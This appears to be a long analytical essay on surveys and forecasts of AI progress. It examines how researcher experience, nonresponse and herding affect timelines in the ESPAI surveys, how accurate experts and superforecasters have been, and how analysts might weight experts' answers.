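| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |
| Start of PhD | By 2018: 58.8% | By 2013: 58.5% | By 2003: 54.7% |
| Years in current field | 5 or more: 54.4% | 10 or more: 51.4% | 20 or more: 48.0% |

The groups in each row overlap, so the table understates the differences between separate groups. Somebody with 25 years in the field, for example, counts towards all three figures in the bottom row. The median respondent had five years in their field. If about half had at least five years, the share among people with less than five years was about 61%, which is 13 percentage points higher than among those with twenty or more.

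AI Impacts describes the effect of seniority on these opinions as small. It does not look small when seniority is measured by years in the field, but the table omits the number of people in each group. If only 50 respondents had twenty years in the field, the margin of error on their 48.0% would be about plus or minus 14 points. With 200 respondents, it would be about 7 points, and the difference from the rest would be fairly convincing.

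The other measures show a weaker or different pattern. People with at least 100 citations were more likely than average to give a 5% chance, so if all the figures come from the same respondents, those with fewer citations must have been less likely than average to do so. Newcomers look more worried than others when experience is measured by years in the field, but less worried when it is measured by citations. A study that used only one of these measures could reach either conclusion about experienced researchers, depending on which it used.

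As with timelines, a single survey can't separate the effects of experience, entry year and selection. The 5% threshold also groups 5% answers with 50% answers, so the table doesn't show whether newcomers agree with one another more than veterans do.

### Senior researchers are less likely to answer

All three surveys reached a somewhat junior part of the field. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, which implies a response rate of about 10%, compared with 15% overall. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

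In the 2016 survey, respondents had started their PhDs an average of 8.6 years before the survey, compared with 11.1 years for non-respondents. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations, and non-respondents averaged 4,500. In the 2019 survey, a third of respondents were still doctoral students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents.

Grace and colleagues tried to keep opinions about AI from affecting who took part by offering $50 or an equivalent reward and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. These steps help keep enthusiasts from being overrepresented, but $50 may not persuade a busy professor or a well-paid engineer to respond.

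Participation fell further in the newest round. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses to 19,874 invitations, a rate of 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents for analysis. Researchers at frontier AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws names from.

The missing industry researchers may matter more to the study of herding than the missing professors, because those who work with unreleased systems have private information. If they rarely answer, most respondents will share the same public evidence, and their forecasts may agree more closely than those of the whole field. Reweighting can correct the share of senior people, but it can't supply the views of those who declined if those views differ from the respondents' views.

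### The same researchers three years later

Surveying the same people over time avoids comparing one generation with another. Zhang and colleagues invited all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey to answer again in 2019. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave HLMI forecasts that could be matched with their earlier ones. Their combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

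The two question formats give quite different pictures of this change. Each of the 49 people answered in the same format both times.

| Question format | People | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2019 | Chance of a change this large if views were stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 27 | 47 years | 40 years | 86% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% | 3% |

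The last column comes from tests that used all three answers from each person. The 27 people who named years hardly changed their minds, and their median date moved from 2063 to 2059. The 22 who named probabilities became much more doubtful, even though their forty-year period now ended three years later. The 14-year delay in the combined date therefore seems to come almost entirely from those 22 people.

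We can't conclude that three more years of experience made researchers more cautious, because Zhang and colleagues asked new and repeat respondents different questions. The 289 new respondents forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, and their combined date was 2060. The 49 repeat respondents forecast, as in 2016, when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined date was 16 years later. The second standard is harder to meet, so we should expect later dates.

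The panel also contains a pattern that could be mistaken for herding. Among the 27 people who gave answers in years, the average answer for a 50% chance fell from 453 years to 125, while the median fell by only seven. A few people must have given enormous numbers in 2016 and smaller ones in 2019. They may have moved towards the consensus after reading the published results, or their first answers may have been careless. Someone who carelessly writes 5,000 years will probably write a smaller number next time, regardless of what they have read. A revision test would count both kinds of change as moves towards the consensus.

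Learning more from repeat respondents would require surveying many more of them, more often, and recording whether they had seen the earlier results. The panel still shows how much a person's forecast can drift for no obvious reason, so we should be careful about treating a single answer as that person's considered view.

### A large shift without convergence

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year in the previous six years. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, and AI became widely discussed. Researchers could have reacted to the new systems or to other people's changing opinions.

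The four publication venues that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 do not explain the shift. Respondents from the original two venues and those who published only at the new ones gave HLMI dates that differed by about three months.

Grace and colleagues say that they did not see forecasts move closer together, as we might expect if people had mainly copied a new consensus. The 2023 average has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 average, but they attribute this to the larger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging". This is evidence against respondents copying a single popular date. It doesn't rule out milder copying, in which everyone shortens their timeline after hearing that others have done so, because that could preserve most of the differences between their forecasts.

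Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. For a task that respondents in 2022 expected in 2032, a shift of that size would cut the time remaining in 2023 from nine years to eight, or by about a tenth. The time remaining until HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24.

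Researchers probably have more private information about tasks close to their own work than about HLMI. If so, they should rely more on other people's opinions when forecasting HLMI, which could make that forecast more sensitive to a change in mood. But ChatGPT may also have been better evidence about generality than about folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition, in which case even honest forecasts would have moved more for HLMI.

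Prendergast and Stole's model implies that people with a public record should have revised their forecasts less than others, while the lived-experience account implies that newcomers should have revised most. Comparing the shift among people with different amounts of experience would test these predictions better than comparing average dates in one year, but it would need much larger experience groups than the 2023 survey used.

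### Whether researchers know what their peers think

People can deliberately copy the consensus only if they have some idea of what it is. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

Forecasts range from a few years to centuries, so this could mean that many respondents wrongly believe their colleagues share their view. But they may also count fairly large differences as "not much". If forecasts vary as much as they did in 2016, about 44% of researchers are within a factor of two of the typical answer, which means between 12 and 48 years if that answer is 24. Someone who says 40 years may know that her colleagues say 24 and still consider this a small disagreement about such an uncertain event.

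The 10% who said "a lot" are harder to reconcile with researchers having an accurate picture of their colleagues' views. If they were the people furthest from the typical answer, they would have expected HLMI in less than about 3 years or more than about 170. Someone who expected it in 100 years would then have called her disagreement with a typical colleague only moderate. Some people with unusual views probably don't realise how unusual they are.

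A forecaster can herd towards a consensus she has misjudged, and the result may not look like herding. Suppose the real consensus is 20 years. Two forecasters each have private evidence as precise as the consensus, but both are wrong about what that consensus is. Each works out what her honest forecast would be if she were right about the consensus, then moves it halfway towards the supposed consensus.

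| | Her own evidence | What she thinks the consensus is | Forecast she considers honest | What she publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 8 years | 40 years | 24 | 32 |
| Second forecaster | 32 years | 10 years | 21 | 15.5 |

If they had known the real consensus, the same habit would have led them to publish 17 and 23 years, 6 years apart. Instead, their published forecasts are 16.5 years apart, and each falls on the opposite side of the real consensus from the forecaster's own evidence. An outsider would take the two forecasters for independent thinkers who disagree strongly. The wide spread of answers in ESPAI is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers form their views independently.

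Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. A respondent in October 2023 who remembered the previous round's result would have thought her colleagues expected HLMI in 2060, when they were about to say 2047. If many people moved their answers towards the old figure, the new average would lag behind their private beliefs. People could also remember the answer to a different question, such as the much later date for automating every occupation.

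Newcomers might misjudge the consensus more than veterans because they know fewer people in the field. But a veteran may rely on conversations from years ago, while a doctoral student follows the current discussion every day. The 2023 question can't settle this because it covered only the amount of disagreement. A future survey could collect two dates from each respondent, her own forecast and her guess at the median answer. Researchers could then measure herding against the consensus each person had in mind, and check whether newcomers or veterans guessed the median more accurately.

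Even in an anonymous survey, a respondent may shift her forecast towards what she believes her colleagues think, because she treats their opinion as evidence. She may sincerely misjudge that opinion, and neither anonymity nor payment for taking part would correct the error.

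## Whether experience makes AI forecasts more accurate

Two kinds of experience might make people better at predicting AI. People may learn from years of research which problems usually turn out to be hard, and from years of scored predictions how often the things they call 70% likely happen. Researchers have compared AI specialists with practised forecasters, but none of the studies in this section compares the accuracy of newcomers to AI and veterans.

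### Milestones from the 2016 survey

The respondents to the 2016 round of ESPAI had experience in AI research but probably little practice at forecasting. Levermore (2023) checked their forecasts for 32 narrow tasks. The survey had asked how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. To allow for that year, Levermore compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023, 6.5 years after it. He judged that they had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks and estimated that the median answers had implied about 9.

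He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the median answers scored 0.21.

Whether 0.21 is a good score depends on what it is compared with. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Picking probabilities at random between 0% and 100% would score 0.33, and picking at random from 10%, 50% and 90%, the only values the survey used, would score 0.36. One reader took 0.25 to be the score for random guessing and concluded that the researchers had barely beaten chance, but accepted the correction when given these figures.

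But all of these baselines are easy to beat, because most of the tasks had not become feasible and a sensible guesser would have expected that. Someone who knew that about 9 of the 32 tasks would be feasible, but not which ones, would give each task a 28% chance and score almost as well as the researchers.

| Forecasts for the 32 tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median answers of the AI researchers | 0.21 |
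| 28% for every task | 0.22 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| The researchers' forecasts shuffled among the tasks, average of all possible shuffles | 0.27 |
| Random probabilities from 0% to 100% | 0.33 |
| Random choices from 10%, 50% and 90% | 0.36 |

Levermore shuffled the forecasts once, got a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. His shuffle was unlucky, and about one in nine would score at least as well as the real forecasts, so the evidence is weak. Levermore suspected that his rounding was unfair to the researchers, since he treated a task between its 10% and 50% dates as having a 10% chance. But interpolating linearly between those dates gives 0.22, which is no better. The researchers seem to have correctly predicted how much progress would happen, but it is unclear whether they correctly predicted which advances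 would occur.

Levermore also simulated researchers who expected everything 1.5 times later or sooner, and reported scores of about 0.27 and 0.29. His published table and stated rounding rule give smaller penalties, with scores of about 0.24 and 0.25. These simulations shift the same median answers in time, so they don't show how real people with early or late timelines did. His analysis also can't show whether newcomers were more accurate than veterans, because that would require scoring each person's answers separately.

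The scores also depend on a few difficult judgements. Levermore's score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when he changed his mind about two tasks. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, another posting of his article, readers argued about whether ChatGPT could already write a high-grade high-school history essay. A history teacher gave one of its essays 5 out of 9. Counting that task as achieved would raise the score to about 0.24.

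A second scoring would be much more informative. By early 2023, the researchers' 50% date had passed for only 8 of the 32 tasks. That date was at most ten years after the survey for 28 of the 32, so a scoring in 2027 could cover nearly the whole set, even with the extra year for feasibility.

### Specialists and superforecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared subject experts with skilled forecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

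| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

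Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to Sarma and colleagues, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH.

Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters in the tournament were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups.

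Comparing superforecasters with other people doesn't show whether practice improves accuracy. Most superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Researchers therefore selected them for their accuracy, which they may have had before they practiced. Their practice was also mostly in geopolitics, where expecting little change may work better than it has in AI.

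### When progress surprises everyone

The experts may have predicted AI progress more accurately because they knew more about AI, or because they expect more from technology in general and AI happened to advance quickly. The tournament's climate questions support the second explanation, since experts also expected more progress there than superforecasters did and were less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 320,000, and the actual figure was 10,000.

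A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose the consensus forecast for each of ten AI milestones is 10 years. One forecaster knows which five are easier and correctly expects them to arrive four years before the other five, so she forecasts 8 years for the easier ones and 12 for the rest. Another knows nothing about the milestones but always expects things to happen early, and forecasts 7 years for all ten.

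| | Her forecasts | Typical error if progress is fast (milestones arrive after 5 and 9 years) | Typical error if progress is slow (after 11 and 15 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which milestones are easier | 8 and 12 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Always leans early | 7 years for all | 2 years | 6.3 years |

If progress is fast, the forecaster who knows nothing looks better. She is also on the correct side of the consensus for all ten milestones, but because all ten arrived early for the same reason, her record is closer to one lucky guess than to ten.

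If newcomers extrapolate from the fast years they have lived through, they will tend to predict early dates and will score well as long as progress stays fast. A veteran who remembers slower periods may know more about which problems are hard and still score worse. Researchers can partly correct for this bias by subtracting each person's average error before comparing people. In the example, the first forecaster would then have no error left, while the second would still miss by 2 years each time. The corrected score measures whether someone knows the order in which milestones will arrive, but a person who had good reasons to expect fast progress overall gets no credit for them.

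### The expert panel since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, includes specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, and pays them partly for accuracy. Its first three surveys drew complete answers from 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers.

Murphy and colleagues recorded the experts' years of relevant experience but did not publish forecasts split by it. Respondents averaged 12 years, compared with 14 in the population the panel was meant to represent. Giving more weight to underrepresented people hardly changed the results, but this doesn't show that experience makes no difference. The weights raised average experience by only about one year, which might be too little to reveal even strong disagreement between veterans and newcomers, and they also adjusted for age, sex, education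 and several other characteristics.

The experts' fields made little difference either. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of fields, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Among the public, Murphy and colleagues had results for 832 people on 24 earlier questions about near-term events, such as temperatures and share prices. The more accurate half of these people gave similar answers to the other half on 50% of 68 AI forecasts, expected less progress on 28% and expected more on 22%. People who were better at forecasting in general therefore didn't consistently expect faster or slower AI progress.

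Some of the panel's forecasts already look too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier systems had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts were still too pessimistic, but the small set makes the improvement look more sudden than it was.

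The spring 2026 survey asked about time horizons as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
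|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast for the whole year and close to the other two groups' medians. If the record doubles once more by December, it will be over six hours, and all three medians will have been much too low. METR published figures for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, but doesn't consider them robust, so they aren't enough to determine which group did best.

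The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. Their median year for AGI is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts, assuming most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition of advanced AI, their median was 14 years later than the experts'.

The superforecasters have also changed their minds more than the experts. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in 2025 and again nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier underestimates. But panel members can also see how their forecasts compare with other people's, so some superforecasters may have moved towards the experts. The institute could separate these explanations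 by hiding earlier results from randomly chosen panel members before it repeats a question.

### A survey of mostly junior forecasters

The people who took AI Digest's survey of expected progress in 2025 had much less experience in AI than the LEAP experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 forecasters, of whom 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% had more than five years of it. Half the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030.

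| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

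The forecasts of test scores were good, but the revenue forecast was poor. A single event can also change people's forecasts substantially. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above it.

In this survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy score averaged −0.014 across the five tests, compared with +0.059 for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Higher accuracy scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. In 2025 the median forecast was not consistently too low on these tests, so forecasting higher did little to improve accuracy.

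We can't conclude that newcomers forecast better than the more senior LEAP panel. The two groups answered different questions at different times, and AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its own newsletter, so its participants probably follow AI progress closely. In a fair test, newcomers and veterans would answer the same questions on the same day.

Knowledge of a particular area may help more than years in the field as a whole. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI researcher Brundage (2018) gave his own predictions a Brier score of 0.22. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense that an area was fashionable. One person's forecasts for one year are weak evidence, but they suggest that deferring to a field's enthusiasts can make forecasts less accurate, even for somebody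 who works in that field.

### From next year to the 2040s

The tournament's organisers looked for correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and views about catastrophic risks by 2100. All were close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so choosing the most accurate participants would not have favoured either the worried or the unworried. This doesn't show whether good short-range forecasters are also right about distant dates, because nobody knows yet which views about risk were right. A belief about risk is also different from a forecast of when HLMI will arrive.

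Short-range questions may also test the wrong knowledge. Someone can forecast next year's test scores well by extending a trend, but a forecast for the 2040s depends on whether the trend will last and whether the tests measure what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who differ crucially on how much test scores indicate about progress towards HLMI. Two such people could predict the same scores for next year but give dates for HLMI that are decades apart, and checking their predictions of next year's scores would not show who was right about HLMI.

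Even when forecasters disagree about the trend itself, their short-term predictions may be too close to tell apart. Suppose one forecaster expects time horizons to double every four months and another expects them to double every six. Starting from 3 hours, they would predict about 8.5 and 6 hours after six months, a gap that one unusually good or bad model could obscure. After five years, their predictions would differ by a factor of 32.

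More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use those outcomes to check whether the people who forecast well over two or three years also did so over eight. This would be the tournament's first direct test of whether accuracy carries over to longer periods, though eight years is still much shorter than the decades that many AI timelines cover.

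## How to weight experience in a survey of AI experts

Anyone who combines answers from a survey of AI researchers has to decide how much weight to give each answer, long before anyone knows who was right. Equal weighting is also a choice. If 80 of 100 respondents are newcomers, it gives newcomers 80% of the total weight.

An analyst might weight veterans and newcomers differently because the survey reached too few veterans, because veterans forecast more accurately, or because veterans' errors are less alike than newcomers' errors. Each reason needs its own evidence, and the three can lead to very different weights. Nobody seems to have tested such weights on AI timelines. The evidence on accuracy comes from economists, stock analysts, volunteers who forecast current events, and panels of scientists and engineers.

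### Correcting for who answered

If a group responds less often than others, an analyst can restore its share by giving each member the weight

weight = group's share of the people invited / group's share of the respondents

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate. Suppose, for illustration, that they made up 20% of the people invited. They would then be 13.8% of respondents and need a weight of 0.20/0.138, or about 1.45. Everyone else would need a weight of about 0.93.

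These weights would hardly change the result. Even if highly cited researchers expected HLMI ten years later than the others, also an invented figure, the average would move by only (0.20 − 0.138) × 10, or about 0.6 years. Weights this close to 1 would reduce the effective sample size by only about 3%.

The correction assumes that the highly cited researchers who answered the survey think like the roughly nine in ten who didn't. If the nonrespondents expected HLMI ten years later than the respondents, the true average for highly cited researchers would be nine years later than the survey suggests. The overall average would then be another 1.8 years too early, which is three times the size of the correction, and reweighting the existing answers would not reveal the error.

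Representation weights are useful if the goal is to estimate more accurately what the invited researchers believe, but they do not help identify better forecasters either.

### Weights from calibration questions

The best-known way to weight experts by accuracy is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke began developing in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

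In the classical model, as *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke 2017) describes it, experts answer two sets of questions. One set covers what the client wants to know. The other consists of calibration questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson 2015) puts the usual number of calibration questions at about ten. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a low value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low.

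The analyst then gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that someone whose stated chances were correct would do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. Here are two invented experts who each answered ten calibration questions.

| | True value below her range | In the lower half of her range | In the upper half | Above her range | Statistical accuracy |
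|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if her stated chances are correct | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| First expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Second expert | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 |

Suppose the second expert's ranges are half as wide, which roughly doubles her information score. Multiplying each expert's accuracy score by their information score gives 0.83 × 1 for the first expert and 0.014 × 2 for the second, so the first gets about 97% of the weight. The model also excludes experts whose statistical accuracy is below a minimum, which is chosen to give the best combined forecast, so the second expert might get no weight at all. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

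To test performance weights fairly, researchers must score them on questions they did not use to set them. Colson and Cooke set weights on 80% of the calibration questions in each of 33 studies and scored them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. Performance-weighted forecasts had slightly lower statistical accuracy on the new questions than equally weighted ones, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, but were considerably more informative.

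Cooke and colleagues also checked whether some experts had just been lucky. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If the experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have been in the top 5% of shuffles in two or three of the 49 studies. It was in 20, so some experts are better than others at judging how much they know.

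Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and that the second of two analyses by Lin and Cheng found no significant difference. In both cases, the researchers removed one calibration question at a time and used the others to set the weights. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question that an expert got wrong raises her weight just before the test on that question. The objection is sound, but the method's inventor co-wrote both favourable studies.

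Most of the reported gain from performance weighting in single-number forecasts comes from asking experts for ranges and combining those properly, rather than from the weights themselves. Cooke and colleagues report that performance weighting improved on a plain average of the experts' middle values by 65%. This is a ratio of errors, equivalent to making errors about 39% smaller. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights already made errors about 32% smaller than the plain average did, so the weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

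The weights can also be unstable. In an ice sheet study with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights, leaving out each possible set of three questions in turn. Seven experts received all the weight in some versions and none in others.

Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding. The 33 panels that Colson and Cooke analysed had between 4 and 21 members, each of whom answered at least seven calibration questions. If the aim is to measure uncertainty, Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing a questionnaire to many experts, which is more or less how ESPAI works. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent about only four of their 39 tasks, too few to give individuals reliable scores. An analyst could still score newcomers and veterans as groups, since the members of each group would together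 cover all the tasks.

### Rewarding people who improve the average

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, weight people by how much they improve the group's forecast. The analyst scores the group's average forecast for a resolved question, then scores it again without one person's forecast. The difference between the two scores is that person's contribution. On their scale, a perfect forecast scores 100, and saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 75.

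Suppose three people forecast whether AI will pass a milestone by a set date, and it does. Their average forecast is 60%, which scores 84.

| Forecaster | Her forecast | Average without her | Score without her | Her contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 91.0 | −7.0 |
| B | 50% | 65% | 87.8 | −3.8 |
| C | 90% | 45% | 69.8 | +14.3 |

The analyst averages each person's contributions over many questions, drops everyone whose average is negative, and weights the rest in proportion to their averages. Removing someone who always repeats the group's average changes nothing, so her contribution is zero and she gets no credit for copying, however accurate the group's average is.

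Budescu and Chen tried this on 104 yes-or-no questions about current events, using 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten. They left out each event in turn to avoid scoring the weights on the data that produced them.

| How they combined the forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weights based on contribution | 88.3 |
| Equal weights for positive contributors only | 86.5 |
| Equal weights for everyone | 83.7 |
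| Weights based on each person's own past scores | 77.4 |

Contribution weights removed 28% of the gap between the equal-weight average and a perfect score. The improvement was only 7% with a logarithmic scoring rule, so its size depends a good deal on the accuracy measure. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of 90 later events. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) then applied them to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

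Weights based on people's own scores did worse than equal weights, which seems to contradict the evidence for the classical model. Budescu and Chen's explanation is that nearly everyone does well on some questions and badly on others, so a person's own score is a poor measure of what she adds to the group. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, and some may have earned high scores on easy ones. Cooke's experts, by contrast, normally answered the same questions as the rest of their panel.

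Contribution weights helped less with professional forecasters. They raised the average score from 57.9 to 61.0 for inflation in Europe and from 53.4 to 54.5 for economic growth, but giving every possible growth range the same probability would have scored 57.2. Weighting can't extract knowledge that nobody in the group has, which may well limit how much it helps with AI timelines in the 2040s.

The volunteers' contributions correlated only weakly with their forecasting experience, education, self-rated knowledge and time spent reading the news. If the same is true of AI researchers, weighting them by their CVs would miss most of what makes somebody useful to the group.

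Stock analysts provide a more direct test of experience as a weight. In *Are All Experts Equally Good?*, Ban and Mansour (2018) studied earnings forecasts for large American companies from 2010 to 2016. They predicted each analyst's next error from six characteristics, including past errors, how recent the forecast was, and how often the analyst had forecast that company's earnings before. They then gave more weight to analysts with smaller predicted errors.

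| Method | Typical improvement on the plain average, S&P 500 companies | NASDAQ-100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for expertise only | 3% | 5% |
| Correction for each analyst's usual lean only | 15% | 22% |
| Both | 20.9% | 27.7% |
| Both, but ignoring experience | 20.5% | 27.4% |

Ban and Mansour found that an analyst's experience added almost no information once they knew her past errors and the age of her forecast. Correcting for her habitual optimism or pessimism about a company helped much more than any weighting of analysts. Survey researchers could try the same correction on AI experts' forecasts of near-term milestones, but a bias that persists in forecasts of quarterly earnings might not persist in forecasts of AI.

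The contribution method has a similar weakness. Someone who always predicts early dates earns a large weight while progress is fast, and keeps it if progress slows.

### When one group's errors are more alike

Independence could justify giving veterans more weight even if they are no more accurate than newcomers. Suppose n people have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. Their average is as accurate as the average of

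n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

people with unrelated errors. With r at 0.3, a hundred people count as about 3.3. A thousand would still count as about 3.3, because the figure can never exceed 1/r.

In an invented survey, 80 newcomers and 20 veterans each have a typical error of 10 years. Newcomers mostly read the same few forecasts, so any two newcomers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for veterans. The two groups' errors are unrelated. The newcomers then provide as much information as 80/40.5, or about 2.0, independent people, and the veterans as much as 20/4.8, or about 4.2.

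The most accurate combination weights each group's average by the inverse of its variance, which here is proportional to these effective numbers. Veterans get 4.2/6.1, or about 68%, of the weight, although they are only 20% of respondents. Each veteran counts about eight times as much as each newcomer. This weighting reduces the typical error of the combined forecast from 5.8 years with equal weights to 4.0 years.

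But the result changes if the veterans also share a bias that the analyst doesn't know about. For instance, they may all remember decades of slow progress and give dates that are too late.

| Veterans' shared bias | Best weight for the veterans | Typical error, veterans at 68% | Veterans at 50% | Veterans at 20% (everyone counts equally) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 4.0 years | 4.3 | 5.8 |
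| 5 years | 51% | 5.3 years | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 years | 29% | 7.9 years | 6.6 | 6.1 |

If the veterans share a bias of more than about six years, the supposedly optimal weights do worse than equal weights. In principle, r should already include any error the veterans share, but an analyst would have to estimate r from short-range questions whose outcomes are known, and a bias about the 2040s might not show up in those.

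The best weights also depend on the other assumptions. If any newcomer's error also had a correlation of 0.2 with any veteran's, the formula would give veterans 88% of the weight. If all the errors were unrelated, weighting veterans at 68% would waste most of the newcomers' information, leaving the hundred answers as informative as about 41. Giving each group half the weight achieves most of the possible gain in the table's first row and loses much less when the veterans are biased.

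An analyst can't measure r from how closely people agree about HLMI, but she can ask where they got their forecasts. If 40 newcomers relied on the same published model, she has good reason to think they share its errors, whatever dates they gave.

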